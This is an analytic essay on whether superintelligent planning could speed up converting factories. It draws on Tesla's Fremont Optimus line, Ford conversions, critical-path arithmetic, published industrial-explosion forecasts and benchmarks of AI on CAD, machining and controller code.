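# Whether superintelligent planning could compress factory retooling time

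## What retooling a factory involves and what limits its speed

Retooling means converting an existing factory to make a different product. Car makers retool modestly whenever a new model replaces an old one. They have to change far more when the new product shares little with the old, as when a plant that built petrol cars switches to electric trucks or, since 2026, to humanoid robots. The plant keeps its building, its power supply and part of its workforce, but engineers have to design, order, install and adjust replacements for much of the machinery before the plant can sell anything new.

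Some writers expect an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. They suppose that superintelligent AI would convert existing plants much faster than people have (about five times faster, in the 2025 scenario AI 2027). Retooling time here means the time from the decision to convert a plant until it sustains its planned output. The speed-up factor is ordinary retooling time divided by retooling time with superintelligent planning. How large it could be depends on which steps take up the time.

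### Six stages of one conversion

Tesla is converting part of its plant in Fremont, California, from making cars to making robots. The City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (28 January 2026) confirmed that the company would end its Model S and Model X lines there and build the Optimus humanoid robot, while the Model 3 and Model Y lines continued. The new line is designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week.

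Design covers both the product and the process for making it. Tesla began designing its Optimus robot well before it named the site. *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (Tesla North, 2025) reports that chief executive Elon Musk promised a production-intent prototype for early 2026 and a million-unit line by the end of that year. On the call for the first quarter of 2026, the third version of the robot was still only "almost ready to demonstrate", though Tesla was already preparing the factory (transcript published by Equibles). Design continued after robots began to come off the line. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the version Tesla means to sell has yet to pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

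Supplier qualification means finding a firm to make each part and proving that it can meet the specification in quantity. A car plant's existing suppliers are of limited help. Humanoid.guide's *Tesla Fremont to End Model S and X* cites local officials who expected the robots to need a different supplier base from cars. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports Musk's remarks in October that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that its output depends on the weakest supplier. The hand, with its custom gears, is the hardest part of the hardware.

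In equipment making, toolmakers and machine builders produce the dies, fixtures, test stands and automated cells. Manufacturers must order much of this equipment many months before they need it. The amount depends on how much the new product differs from the old one. When one car maker switched to aluminium bodies, every station on the line needed new tooling, and studies of ways to reuse the old equipment only confirmed the need for a new body shop, according to an account published by the materials society ASM International. By contrast, Ford once retooled its Kentucky Truck plant in about seven weeks. It did so by shipping in a body shop from a mothballed plant in Norfolk, Virginia, according to the trade magazine Assembly.

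Installing a new production line starts with removing the old one. Tesla closed custom orders at the end of March 2026 and ended regular car production in early April, with a last 350 cars to follow, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). After the final cars left in May, crews stripped out the old line in 46 days, Dnistran reports in *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*, citing a Tesla video. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) then described the first Optimus lines as being installed. Musk told analysts that most of the equipment was in place by 21 October, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

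Debugging has two parts. Commissioning is switching on the installed equipment and making it work as one line, and ramp-up is raising output from the first saleable unit to the planned level. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) notes that Tesla reported its first production-quality robots in October and described the line as in "early ramp", without giving a unit count. Lambert relays figures showing that weekly output had risen from a few dozen robots in small-batch testing in the second quarter to several hundred in August. Lambert also relays complaints that parts were misaligned on the line and that suppliers could not hold quality at volume. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* quotes Musk's estimate that the rest of the ramp-up, to 20,000 robots a week, will take at least a year, perhaps a little more.

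Finally, the factory has to train people to run the new line. Lambert reports that Tesla moved workers and engineers over from the Model S and X lines, and dozens more from Model Y. Ford is converting its assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric trucks and retrained its workers at a development centre in Michigan, according to Kothari's *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*. For new plants, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that most jobs in a robot factory need no highly advanced skills, so training could run alongside construction.

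The six stages can therefore overlap. At Fremont, design overlapped with every other stage, and Tesla was still sorting out suppliers while it debugged the line. Some steps do have a fixed order. Crews cannot install a machine until it has been built and the old line has been cleared from its spot, and engineers cannot debug the line as a whole until all of it is in place. Overlap is also risky because a late design change can turn a finished tool into scrap.

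Car makers overlap retooling with production most in ordinary model changes. ASM International describes a traditional method in which the body shop keeps some spare stations among the working ones. Crews install tooling for the new model in these stations before the changeover. Production then shifts gradually to the new model, so engineers can tune the new tools while the plant still builds the old one. Crews then strip the old stations, which become the spares for the next changeover. The switch to aluminium ruled out this method because no station could serve both bodies. A change from cars to robots would presumably rule it out too.

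### Retooling time and shutdown time

Shutdown time is the part of retooling time when the plant makes nothing. Companies and journalists tend to publish this number because the shutdown has a visible beginning and end. At Fremont, the converted hall was idle for at most five and a half months, from early May to the 21 October announcement, and for less if the August robots came off the new line. Retooling time, counted from the January announcement to Musk's earliest date for 20,000 robots a week, is nearly 21 months, almost four times as long. Even that count leaves out earlier planning, since Tesla was planning a million-unit line in October 2025.

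A published "eight-month retool" usually leaves out the design and ordering done before the plant stopped and the ramp-up after it restarted. Ford's Louisville plant shows how unreliable such figures can be. Denain and Rivière cite it as a conversion done in 8 to 10 months, within their range of 6 to 10 months for a full retool in the United States. Ford told Kothari in August 2026 that the conversion had taken less than a year, but then corrected itself and said the work was still under way. The plant is due to produce prototypes in the first quarter of 2027, and *Inside Ford’s $2B overhaul of its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant* (Compton, 2026) gives 2027 for production of the truck itself.

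Two other Ford sites have no early shutdown figure, and their timelines can be counted from the decision to change products, which is the right starting point. In December 2025 Ford dropped its plan to build electric pickups at a new plant in Tennessee and chose petrol trucks instead. WKMS's *Ford changed direction on plans for its West Tennessee plant* (2026) gives 2029 as the expected start of production, at least three years after the decision, even though the plant had no existing output to interrupt. A battery factory in Glendale, Kentucky, closed when its owners announced a change of plan that same month. WKYU's *A Kentucky town bet big on Ford's EV strategy* (2026) reports that Ford intends to reopen it for storage batteries in late 2027, nearly two years later. Both timelines may overstate how long the engineering takes, because Ford may have been in no hurry to add capacity in a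 weak market.

The distinction matters when someone claims a speed-up. If Tesla had eliminated the idle period at Fremont and changed nothing else, the total time would have fallen from 21 months to about 15 and a half, a speed-up factor of roughly 1.35. Dividing a historical retooling time by a future shutdown time would give a much larger but meaningless factor.

### Four sources of delay

Within each stage, time goes to four kinds of delay.

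Cognitive time is time spent designing, deciding, searching, scheduling and coordinating. It includes the time engineers take to design a gear for a robot's finger, a manager takes to look for a second supplier, or a technician spends trying to work out why parts arrive at a station misaligned. Better or faster thinking could reduce all of this time.

Physical time is the time spent machining, curing, moving, testing and running real equipment. Ford poured concrete over 230,000 square feet of floor at Louisville, and a better plan would not have made it harden faster. Similarly, to show that a robot's hand lasts for thousands of hours, engineers must run it for thousands of hours or find a harsher, shorter test whose results they have reason to trust.

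Retooling time also includes queueing and transport. Queue time is the time an order spends waiting for a busy machine, supplier or crew, as opposed to touch time, when someone is working on it. The finished work then has to travel to the next site. A good scheduler can remove some queues by booking early or finding an idle shop. Where every capable shop is full, capacity is short, and a better schedule only changes who waits. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output of planetary reducers, a type of gearbox used in robot joints, would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if robots took all of it. That is half the design rate of the single line at Fremont. Their figure assumes a fairly simple robot, and they expect reducer production to grow, but someone has to build the extra capacity first.

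Permission is the time spent waiting for others to consent through permits, contracts or labour agreements. In Tennessee, Ford had to review its revised plans with state and local officials because its $900 million incentive package came with job commitments. At Glendale, workers voted by a margin of 11 votes to join the United Auto Workers union. The company challenged 41 ballots and then the labour board's ruling for the union, which left it unclear whether Ford's new venture would recognise the union. Superintelligent lawyers might draft better filings overnight, but the board would still rule on its own schedule unless its members also changed how they work.

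### The critical path

Adding up all the delay in a project does not give its length, since many tasks run side by side. What sets the length is the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each must wait for the one before. Take a conversion with four tasks and invented durations:

| Task | Duration | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design the line | 4 months | the decision |
| Make the machines | 8 months | design |
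| Train the workers | 3 months | design |
| Install and debug | 6 months | machines and training |

The chain of steps that includes the machines takes 4 + 8 + 6 = 18 months, and the chain that includes training takes 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 months. The project therefore lasts 18 months, and training has five months of slack. If an AI tutor cut training from three months to one day, the workers would be ready sooner, but the project would still take 18 months because the machines would arrive no earlier.

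Shortening a step on the critical path shortens the project only until another chain of steps becomes the longest. If toolmakers could deliver the machines in two months instead of eight, the chain through the machines would fall to 12 months. But the chain through training would still take 13, so the project would shrink by five months rather than six.

### The limit on speed-up

Let c be the cognitive share of the critical path and k the factor by which thinking gets faster. If the path originally took one unit of time, the part that is not cognitive still takes 1 − c, and the cognitive part now takes c/k. The speed-up factor is the old length divided by the new:

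S = 1/(1 − c + c/k)

Computer engineers call this expression Amdahl's law and use it to bound the gain from speeding up one part of a program. With c = 0.5 and k = 100, S is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Thinking ten times faster already gives 1.8, and infinitely fast thinking gives exactly 2. In the four-task example, if design is all thinking and the other tasks on the critical path involve none, then c is 4/18 and a hundredfold gain in thinking speed yields a factor of only 1.28. Faster thinking alone can yield a factor of five only if thinking makes up at least four-fifths of the critical path.

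The assumption tested here is that excellent planning is unlimited, but the machines are today's and humans do the physical work. This makes k arbitrarily large and leaves the other kinds of work unchanged. The assumption allows AI-directed labour, in which human workers do physical tasks under detailed, real-time instruction from AI. Robots that do the physical work themselves are a separate, later assumption, because people must first convert factories to build them in large numbers. Denain and Rivière exclude both possibilities and assume ordinary engineers, managers and workers throughout, so their figures are the baseline that superintelligent planning would have to beat.

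The formula overstates the gain when another chain of tasks becomes critical, as training did in the example, and understates it when a better plan removes physical work or waiting instead of just being ready sooner. For example, a design with fewer parts needs fewer tools, and a good simulation may eliminate a round of prototypes. Ford's managers shipped an existing body shop from Norfolk to Kentucky instead of speeding up the machining for a new one.

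## What the scenarios claim about conversion speed

Forecasts of an industrial explosion involve three measures of speed: the time to convert a single plant, the growth of robot output across all plants, and the doubling time of an economy, meaning how long its machines, buildings and power stations would take to produce an equal amount of new ones.

These speeds can change independently. Suppose ten car plants each take a year to convert and then make a million robots a year each. If all ten owners start together, annual output rises from zero to ten million within a year. If they convert one plant after another, output takes a decade to reach ten million. Each conversion takes a year in both cases, so the speed-up factor is 1. A forecast of explosive growth in robot output may therefore assume only that many firms retool at once.

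### Converting car plants to make robots

The April 2025 scenario AI 2027 makes the most direct claim about retooling time. In it, superintelligent AIs oversee the conversion of car factories, and output reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, say in a note that this conversion goes "about 5x faster" than car makers' switch to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess, allowing for bottlenecks, at what a million superintelligences could achieve by directing the work, but say they are very uncertain. The note does not list the bottlenecks or estimate the delay each would cause.

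The claim is demanding because its baseline is wartime conversion. Urgency alone could explain some of the gain over a peacetime conversion, but governments at war had already stopped civilian car production and steered materials to the converted plants, so a further factor of five has to come from something other than urgency. For scale, a conversion five times as fast as Tesla's at Fremont would take about four months instead of nearly 21.

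Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), arrived at a much larger output by asking how much material the car industry handles. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. Todd takes a car to weigh 1,500 kg and a robot 80 kg, and assumes that a converted factory would be half as productive by weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 1.7 billion robots a year

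1.7 billion × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year, or about one for every eight people alive. He thinks the industry could reach that rate "perhaps in under five years". The arithmetic gives the size of the converted industry but not the time needed to convert it. He bases the five years on the observation that car companies switched to making planes and tanks "in a matter of years" during the war. Owners would have a strong motive to convert quickly if, as Todd estimates, a mass-produced robot would cost less than a dollar an hour to run.

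Weight is a crude measure of what a car plant could make. Much of a car is pressed and welded sheet metal, whereas a humanoid robot has dozens of joints that need motors, gearboxes and sensors. The assumption of 50% efficiency is the only allowance for this difference. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output of planetary reducers, a type of gearbox, would be enough for only 0.05% of Todd's billion robots. Todd presents his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, names sensors as a possible bottleneck and asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be.

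Todd also estimates how long scaling up would take if car factories were unusable. Starting from about 10,000 robots a year, output would have to double nearly 17 times to reach a billion. At one doubling a year, which Tesla matched or beat in many years of its growth as a car maker, that would take 17 years. In Todd's account, converting existing plants therefore saves about 12 years.

Todd treats superintelligence as a separate multiplier. He guesses that it could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the historical record, which would shorten five years to between six months and two and a half years. His reasons are that advanced AI would help manage factory construction and that the first robots could work around the clock building more factories. Only the first reason involves planning, and Todd does not say how much of the speedup would come from each.

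In an exchange with Todd, Kokotajlo guessed that world output could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. For comparison, he supposed that humans who saw robots as the key to winning a world war would raise output tenfold every year, going from 10,000 to a billion in five years. The two estimates again differ by a factor of five, but here the factor describes the growth of a whole industry and includes the effect of governments waiving red tape. The human baseline is also generous, since Kokotajlo's own reading of the wartime aircraft figures was that output rose tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. Even with two years of tenfold growth at the start, robot output on that path would take about 12 years to reach a billion.

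### Robots that build more robots

The number of car plants is limited. Once firms have converted the useful ones, further growth depends on how quickly robots and factories can make more of both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a simple estimate of that speed. A good humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and would earn roughly twice that in a year, so it would pay for itself in under six months. Owners who spent the earnings on more robots could double the robot population within months. The paper deliberately leaves the time it takes to build factories out of this estimate.

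Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to include that time in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. They assume today's physical technology, plentiful AI labour and robots that AI can control as well as people control their bodies. They estimate the initial doubling time in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast factories could reproduce themselves is to compare the value they add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturing held about $2.10 of physical capital for every dollar of value it added that year. If all of that added value took the form of new factories and machines, the sector would need about two years to double its capital. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman AI running the equipment could cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, and they settle on about a year or less. That factor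 is the closest they come to a multiplier for planning, but it applies to the output of a running factory, so a firm can't use it to estimate how much sooner a converted plant would open.

The other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much work, and expert direction perhaps doubles that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen this estimate, partly because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, makers have to pay for new factories within the year, and that part of a robot's cost rises tenfold.

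The second reason is that building faster costs more. A new factory currently takes one to two years to build. To double the robot population in five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar call a fiftyfold speed-up. They expect this to add very large costs and think it would probably require significant advances in technology. Both problems become less serious at a doubling time of around two years. They then lower the estimate to about a year to account for savings on human cognitive labour. Factory construction therefore accounts for most of the gap between a doubling time of five months and one of a year or two.

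Converting existing plants plays only a small part in this analysis. Davidson and Hadshar note that owners would at first reallocate existing capital to robot production, helping early growth, but they don't quantify this. Their confidence is also limited. The main text of the note gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "a few years". Both estimates are for a world in which robots have already replaced manual workers. Before that, they expect a phase of AI-directed labour, with a one-time gain in physical output of perhaps tenfold.

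Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar argument based on weight. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, and they estimate, by comparison with the Empire State Building, that the factory itself weighs well under a million tons. This suggests that a factory can process more than its own weight in a year. Like Todd's estimate, it doesn't show whether a factory could produce the particular machines that another factory needs.

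### Doubling a whole economy

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He doesn't assume superintelligence or any new technology. He uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. He combines these with tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns to calculate the fastest rate at which every industry could grow at the same rate if the economy reinvested everything it made.

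Using American production methods from 2017, an economy that could manufacture its own workers would double roughly every year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output and because there would be no one to staff extra factories. An economy that made its own workers would not face the staffing limit, and Binder finds that it would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

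The simplest version of the calculation has one industry. If each dollar of capital produces a dollars of new capital a year, and the owners reinvest all of it, capital grows at the rate a. In his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models construction lags as a pure delay. Capital goods that leave the factory at one moment start work only after a time τ, and in the meantime they produce nothing. The growth rate g then has to satisfy

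g = a · e^(−gτ)

Binder's figure for a in an economy that runs its plants around the clock is 0.79 a year. At that value, capital doubles in ten and a half months if there is no lag. A half-year lag reduces the growth rate g to about 0.59 a year and lengthens the doubling time to 14 months.

The full model has about 400 industries and separate lags for structures and equipment. These are the results when equipment takes three months to come into use:

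| Lag for structures | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 3 months | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 6 months | 0.63 | 13 months |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 15 months |
| 2 years | 0.47 | 18 months |

Cutting the lag for structures from two years to three months is an eightfold speed-up, yet it shortens the doubling time by less than a third. An economy could therefore double every year or so even if its builders worked at a fairly ordinary pace. The converse also holds: a forecast of yearly doubling is no evidence that anyone can retool a factory five times faster. (Binder's lags are shorter than the construction times behind them. Builders commit materials gradually, so he counts a six-month build as a lag of about three months.)

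Delays in bringing factories into use matter more when the economy grows faster. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the automated economy change its production methods, for example by doing without offices and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. At that pace, the economy would go through between three-quarters of a doubling and one and a half doublings while a factory took six months to come into use.

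All these rates describe an economy that already consists largely of machine builders, metalworks and construction firms. Today's economy has a different makeup, and Binder expects its total output to take several years to double for the first time after full automation becomes possible. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy production first doubles in 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and new capital is productive immediately, or in about four years with realistic construction lags. The second doubling takes roughly half as long.

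Binder also tests whether reusing old factories and buildings would speed up this transition. His model allows existing capital to be dismantled and its components reused. Even if nothing is lost in dismantling, energy production doubles only a few months sooner. Most existing capital is already used to make things people need, and most of what could be spared is housing, shops and offices, which are of little use for building factories.

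Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, expect the robot economy to gain hugely at first from trading with the human economy and cannibalising its equipment. The two views are compatible because they concern different quantities. Energy production is already large, so doubling it takes a great deal of new capital, but robot production starts near zero and a handful of converted plants could multiply it. Retooling speed could therefore determine how soon the first ten million robots appear but hardly affect when the economy doubles.

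The forecasts can also be roughly compared by their robot numbers. Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year. He compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that the world could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, given a very strong surge in demand. AI 2027's million robots a month comes to 12 million a year, which is within that range but about two years earlier. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

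### The slower view

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects the spread of robots to take much longer. He debated the question with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a first prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He does not think today's humanoids are close to such a prototype.

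Lee argues mainly from experience with simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, although he knows of no major hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects that the cost of making them reliable and repairing them has held them back. A humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying, however many a factory could make.

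Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand their own physical infrastructure within ten years. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if robot production were clearly doubling every year. Lee agreed that growth becomes quite predictable once manufacturing starts to scale up, but he thinks repairability is a separate problem and much harder to forecast.

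Lee's range is close to the 17 years that Todd calculates for yearly doubling without car factories, though Lee counts robots in use and Todd counts annual output. Neither estimate includes the effects of superintelligence. Lee's examples show how long people take to make a machine dependable, but not how much of that time they spend finding faults and how much they spend waiting for parts to wear out. Better thinking would shorten only the time spent finding faults.

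Lee also points to tacit knowledge as a difficulty, meaning the know-how that workers have but have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that a sufficiently capable AI would work it out by trial and error. Converting a factory with human workers is easier, since the people who know the machines are still there to ask. Lee accepts that AI could in principle run a society by instructing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse.

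In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic effects of AI will unfold over decades, because organisations and institutions change slowly even when a technology works. One of their examples is the electric motor. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned whole buildings and ways of working around it. This is evidence about retooling, but mainly about how long owners took to learn what to build. A superintelligent planner might find the better layout at once, but it would still have to persuade the owners, and they would have to pay for the new building.

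Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says people expect the transition to take decades because of two kinds of bottleneck: limits on AI progress, such as computing power, and limits on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Each slows the other, because better AI needs more chip factories. AI 2027 responds to the first by arguing that smarter researchers make better use of the computers they have. Its claim about the second, a fivefold speedup in factory conversion, has much less evidence behind it.

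### Speed-ups for separate stages

A single multiplier does not show which stages would shrink. *AI 2040* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project's successor to *AI 2027*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year during the delay. Because this growth would come before superintelligence, it cannot show how much superintelligent planning would speed up a conversion.

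Analysis at the level of engineering is rare. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for researchers to work out designs in detail under explicit assumptions about AI, and its authors could think of only one public example, Binder's work on energy production. Binder also comes closest to a breakdown by stage, in an appendix to Part 3 of his series. There he sets out how far he assumes human-level AI, with robot crews, would compress each kind of delay:

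| Source of delay | Assumed change |
|---|---|
| Permits and administration | Eliminated |
| Construction and fabrication | Reduced to the fastest times on record |
| Commissioning in heavy industry | About 3 times faster |
| Production cycles in most manufacturing | 3 times faster |
| Transport | 1.3 to 3 times faster, depending on the mode |
| Curing of concrete products | No change |

These figures are inputs to a growth model, and Binder says he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance. Several of the gains depend on robots that work day and night, so a conversion that relied on human crews would gain less. He assigns no delay to services and intellectual property, which in effect makes design instantaneous.

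Binder also leaves out queues. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but a customer may wait years for one because manufacturers have a backlog. Counting only the three months is reasonable for an economy in which transformer factories multiply along with everything else. But a firm that converts a plant in the first year of an industrial explosion would have to join the existing queue at the same time as many others.

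In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who works on chip production yields suggests that AI with human-level abilities might plan and design a facility 10 times faster and do the work of process and equipment engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster. That would almost eliminate white-collar work as a constraint, but the engineer still doubts that chip manufacturing as a whole would speed up by much.

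## Designing the product and the production process

Before toolmakers cut any metal, engineers have to settle what the product is, how the plant will make each part and how the machines will work together. Most of this work is decision-making, so superintelligent planning should help more here than anywhere else. In Binder's growth model, design takes no time. But engineers also learn by building a product and running it until something breaks, and that physical work takes time.

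### From product design to control code

Product designers make a three-dimensional computer-aided design (CAD) model of every part and choose each part's material and tolerances, meaning how far each dimension may differ from the drawing. In design for manufacture, they change the parts so that a plant can make them cheaply and reliably. They might replace four screws with a snap fit, or round off an inside corner that is too sharp for any cutter to make.

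Process planners then write a plan for making each part, which lists the operations in order, with the machine, tools and cutting speed for each. Layout planners use these plans to decide how many stations the line needs and where they go. Even running nonstop, Tesla's line at Fremont would have to finish a robot every 30 seconds to make 20,000 a week. An assembly step that takes two minutes would therefore need at least four stations working side by side.

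Tool designers draw the dies and moulds, and the fixtures that hold a part in exactly the right place. Control engineers write the code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and operate motors, conveyors and grippers. They can't finish until they know which sensors and grippers the line will have.

A problem at one step often forces changes to earlier ones. Suppose a robot's finger housing has a deep, narrow pocket. The holder that grips the cutter is wider than the pocket and would hit the housing before the cutter reached the bottom, so the process planner asks for a shallower pocket. The gear inside no longer fits, so the designer changes the gear, and then someone has to redraw the fixture and adjust the gripper code. If four departments each take a week to get round to a one-hour change, the revision takes a month but involves only half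 a day of work.

Some loops also include a prototype. Let t be the thinking time in each round, b the time to build and test the prototype, and p the chance that the test sends the engineers round again. The expected total is

(t + b) / (1 − p)

Suppose each attempt at a design takes two weeks of thinking and six weeks of building, and each build has a one-in-two chance of failing and sending the designer back to the start. The expected total is 16 weeks. Instant thinking would cut it to 12. If better designs also lowered the chance of failure to one in ten, the total would drop to under seven weeks. A superintelligent designer would therefore save more time by avoiding failed builds than by thinking faster.

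### What AI can already do

Published tests cover fragments of this work, mostly single parts or short programs, and almost all of them take place in simulation.

*Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026) tested language models on product design by asking them to write code that would generate the shapes of 600 single parts from written descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, allowed three retries, failed to produce a valid shape for 11% to 20% of the simplest parts, depending on the style of description, and for 68% to 74% of the most complex ones. Its valid shapes for the simplest parts overlapped the intended ones by only about 60% on average.

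Results are much better on a narrow range of parts. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) tested models on 97 problems involving plates, boxes, flanged cylinders and L-brackets, and the four best produced valid geometry in 99% of cases. Combining parts is harder. *TOOLCAD* (2026), which trained small models to operate CAD software, reports that success on multi-part tasks fell from 87% to 30% as the tasks became more complex. The strongest models have improved since these tests, so the scores are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what AI can do today.

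Process planning has advanced quickly. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-4 could write machining code only for simple operations such as drilling. *MillBill* (2026) presents a system that turns a CAD model into a complete milling program. A language model chooses the operations and tools, and conventional software computes the cutter's path, simulates the cut and reports any errors for the model to correct. The developers tested it on 100 parts from a public library, 90 of which needed machining from more than one side. In their simulator, the programs left 97.4% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra reached 94.3%, but it had to write its own geometry code, with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback.

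The conventional software scored 97.0% with no language model, so AI contributed little to the accuracy. The speed matters more for retooling. *MillBill* took 16 minutes per part on average, so one installation could plan a thousand milled parts in about 11 days. However, a single gouge can ruin a part, so a high average score doesn't make every part usable. The simulator also leaves out clamping, vibration, tool wear and the bending of the cutter, so a program that passes may still cut a bad part.

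Controller code can also look right without working. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 301 programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a correct program at every controller cycle. Across all models and methods, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote the code directly, the pass rate fell from 87% for the shortest programs to 49% for those over 80 lines. Generating several versions and choosing among them with AI-written tests raised the overall pass rate from 75% to 83%.

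*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) went further and connected the code to a simulated plant. One kind of program it describes tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, the lift goes up without the part. Across 100 tasks, each run under several conditions, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 24.5% of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. It also broke safety rules in about a third of the hard material-handling cases and two-thirds of the hard motion-control cases.

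The models wrote each program in a single pass, with no tools and no chance to see the plant run or revise the code. Correct programs written for the benchmark passed every case, so the failures came from poor reasoning and not from any limit of the equipment. A superintelligent programmer should avoid them, at least where the simulation matches the real machines. (Engineers can also test controller code against a model of the line before they switch the line on, a practice called virtual commissioning.)

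Carmakers plan layouts with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a plant and its equipment. Schmerbeck's *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory* gives the company's own figures. Before a launch, BMW has to check that the new car won't hit anything as it moves along the line. This used to take almost four weeks, because staff guided a real car body through the plant, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty and clean the paint tanks. A simulation based on design data and 3D scans now takes three days. BMW also projects savings of up to 30% in production planning costs.

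A ninefold gain on one check is weak evidence of how much faster the whole planning job could become. BMW was also fitting new cars to existing lines, which it could scan. In a conversion from cars to robots, planners could still scan the building, but they would have to model a line that nobody had yet built. NVIDIA, whose technology BMW uses, says that planners at BMW's Debrecen plant use a digital twin to lay out the factory and position robots in tight spaces. It gives no figure for the time saved.

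### Tests that need a real product

A simulation can include only the loads, materials and types of failure that engineers know about. Crash software, for example, divides a car body into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one bends or tears. It needs data on how the steel, welds and glue behave at crash speeds. For a new alloy or adhesive, someone first has to pull samples apart in a laboratory. Once the model matches a few real crashes, engineers can try hundreds of designs on a computer and crash-test only the most promising ones.

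*工信部等四部门印发新规征求意见稿* (徐, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper People's Daily, cites physical tests in which the doors of cars with electronic handles popped out successfully after a side impact only 67% of the time, compared with 98% for mechanical handles. A simulation of the car body alone would not reproduce this difference, because it would leave out the handle's power supply.

Ageing takes longer to test than a crash. Engineers can often speed it up by raising the temperature, since many of the chemical reactions that weaken plastics, glues and electronics then run faster. A standard formula gives the acceleration:

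A = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to start the reaction. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 40°C ages about 26 times faster at 85°C, so two weeks in an oven simulate a year of use. But engineers have to measure E for each material, and the formula fails if the heat causes damage that doesn't occur in normal use, such as melting. It also doesn't cover mechanical wear. Testing a hundred robot hands at once doesn't shorten the time each one takes to reach 5,000 hours, which is about seven months of continuous running.

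A superintelligent engineer could choose better tests and learn more from each one. It might predict how long a robot hand will last from the first traces of wear. But at least for a new design, someone would have to check that prediction against hands that had worn out. Skipping this check would be very tempting and very risky. If Tesla's line were making 20,000 robots a week and a fault took six months to appear, about 520,000 robots would have left the factory before anyone noticed.

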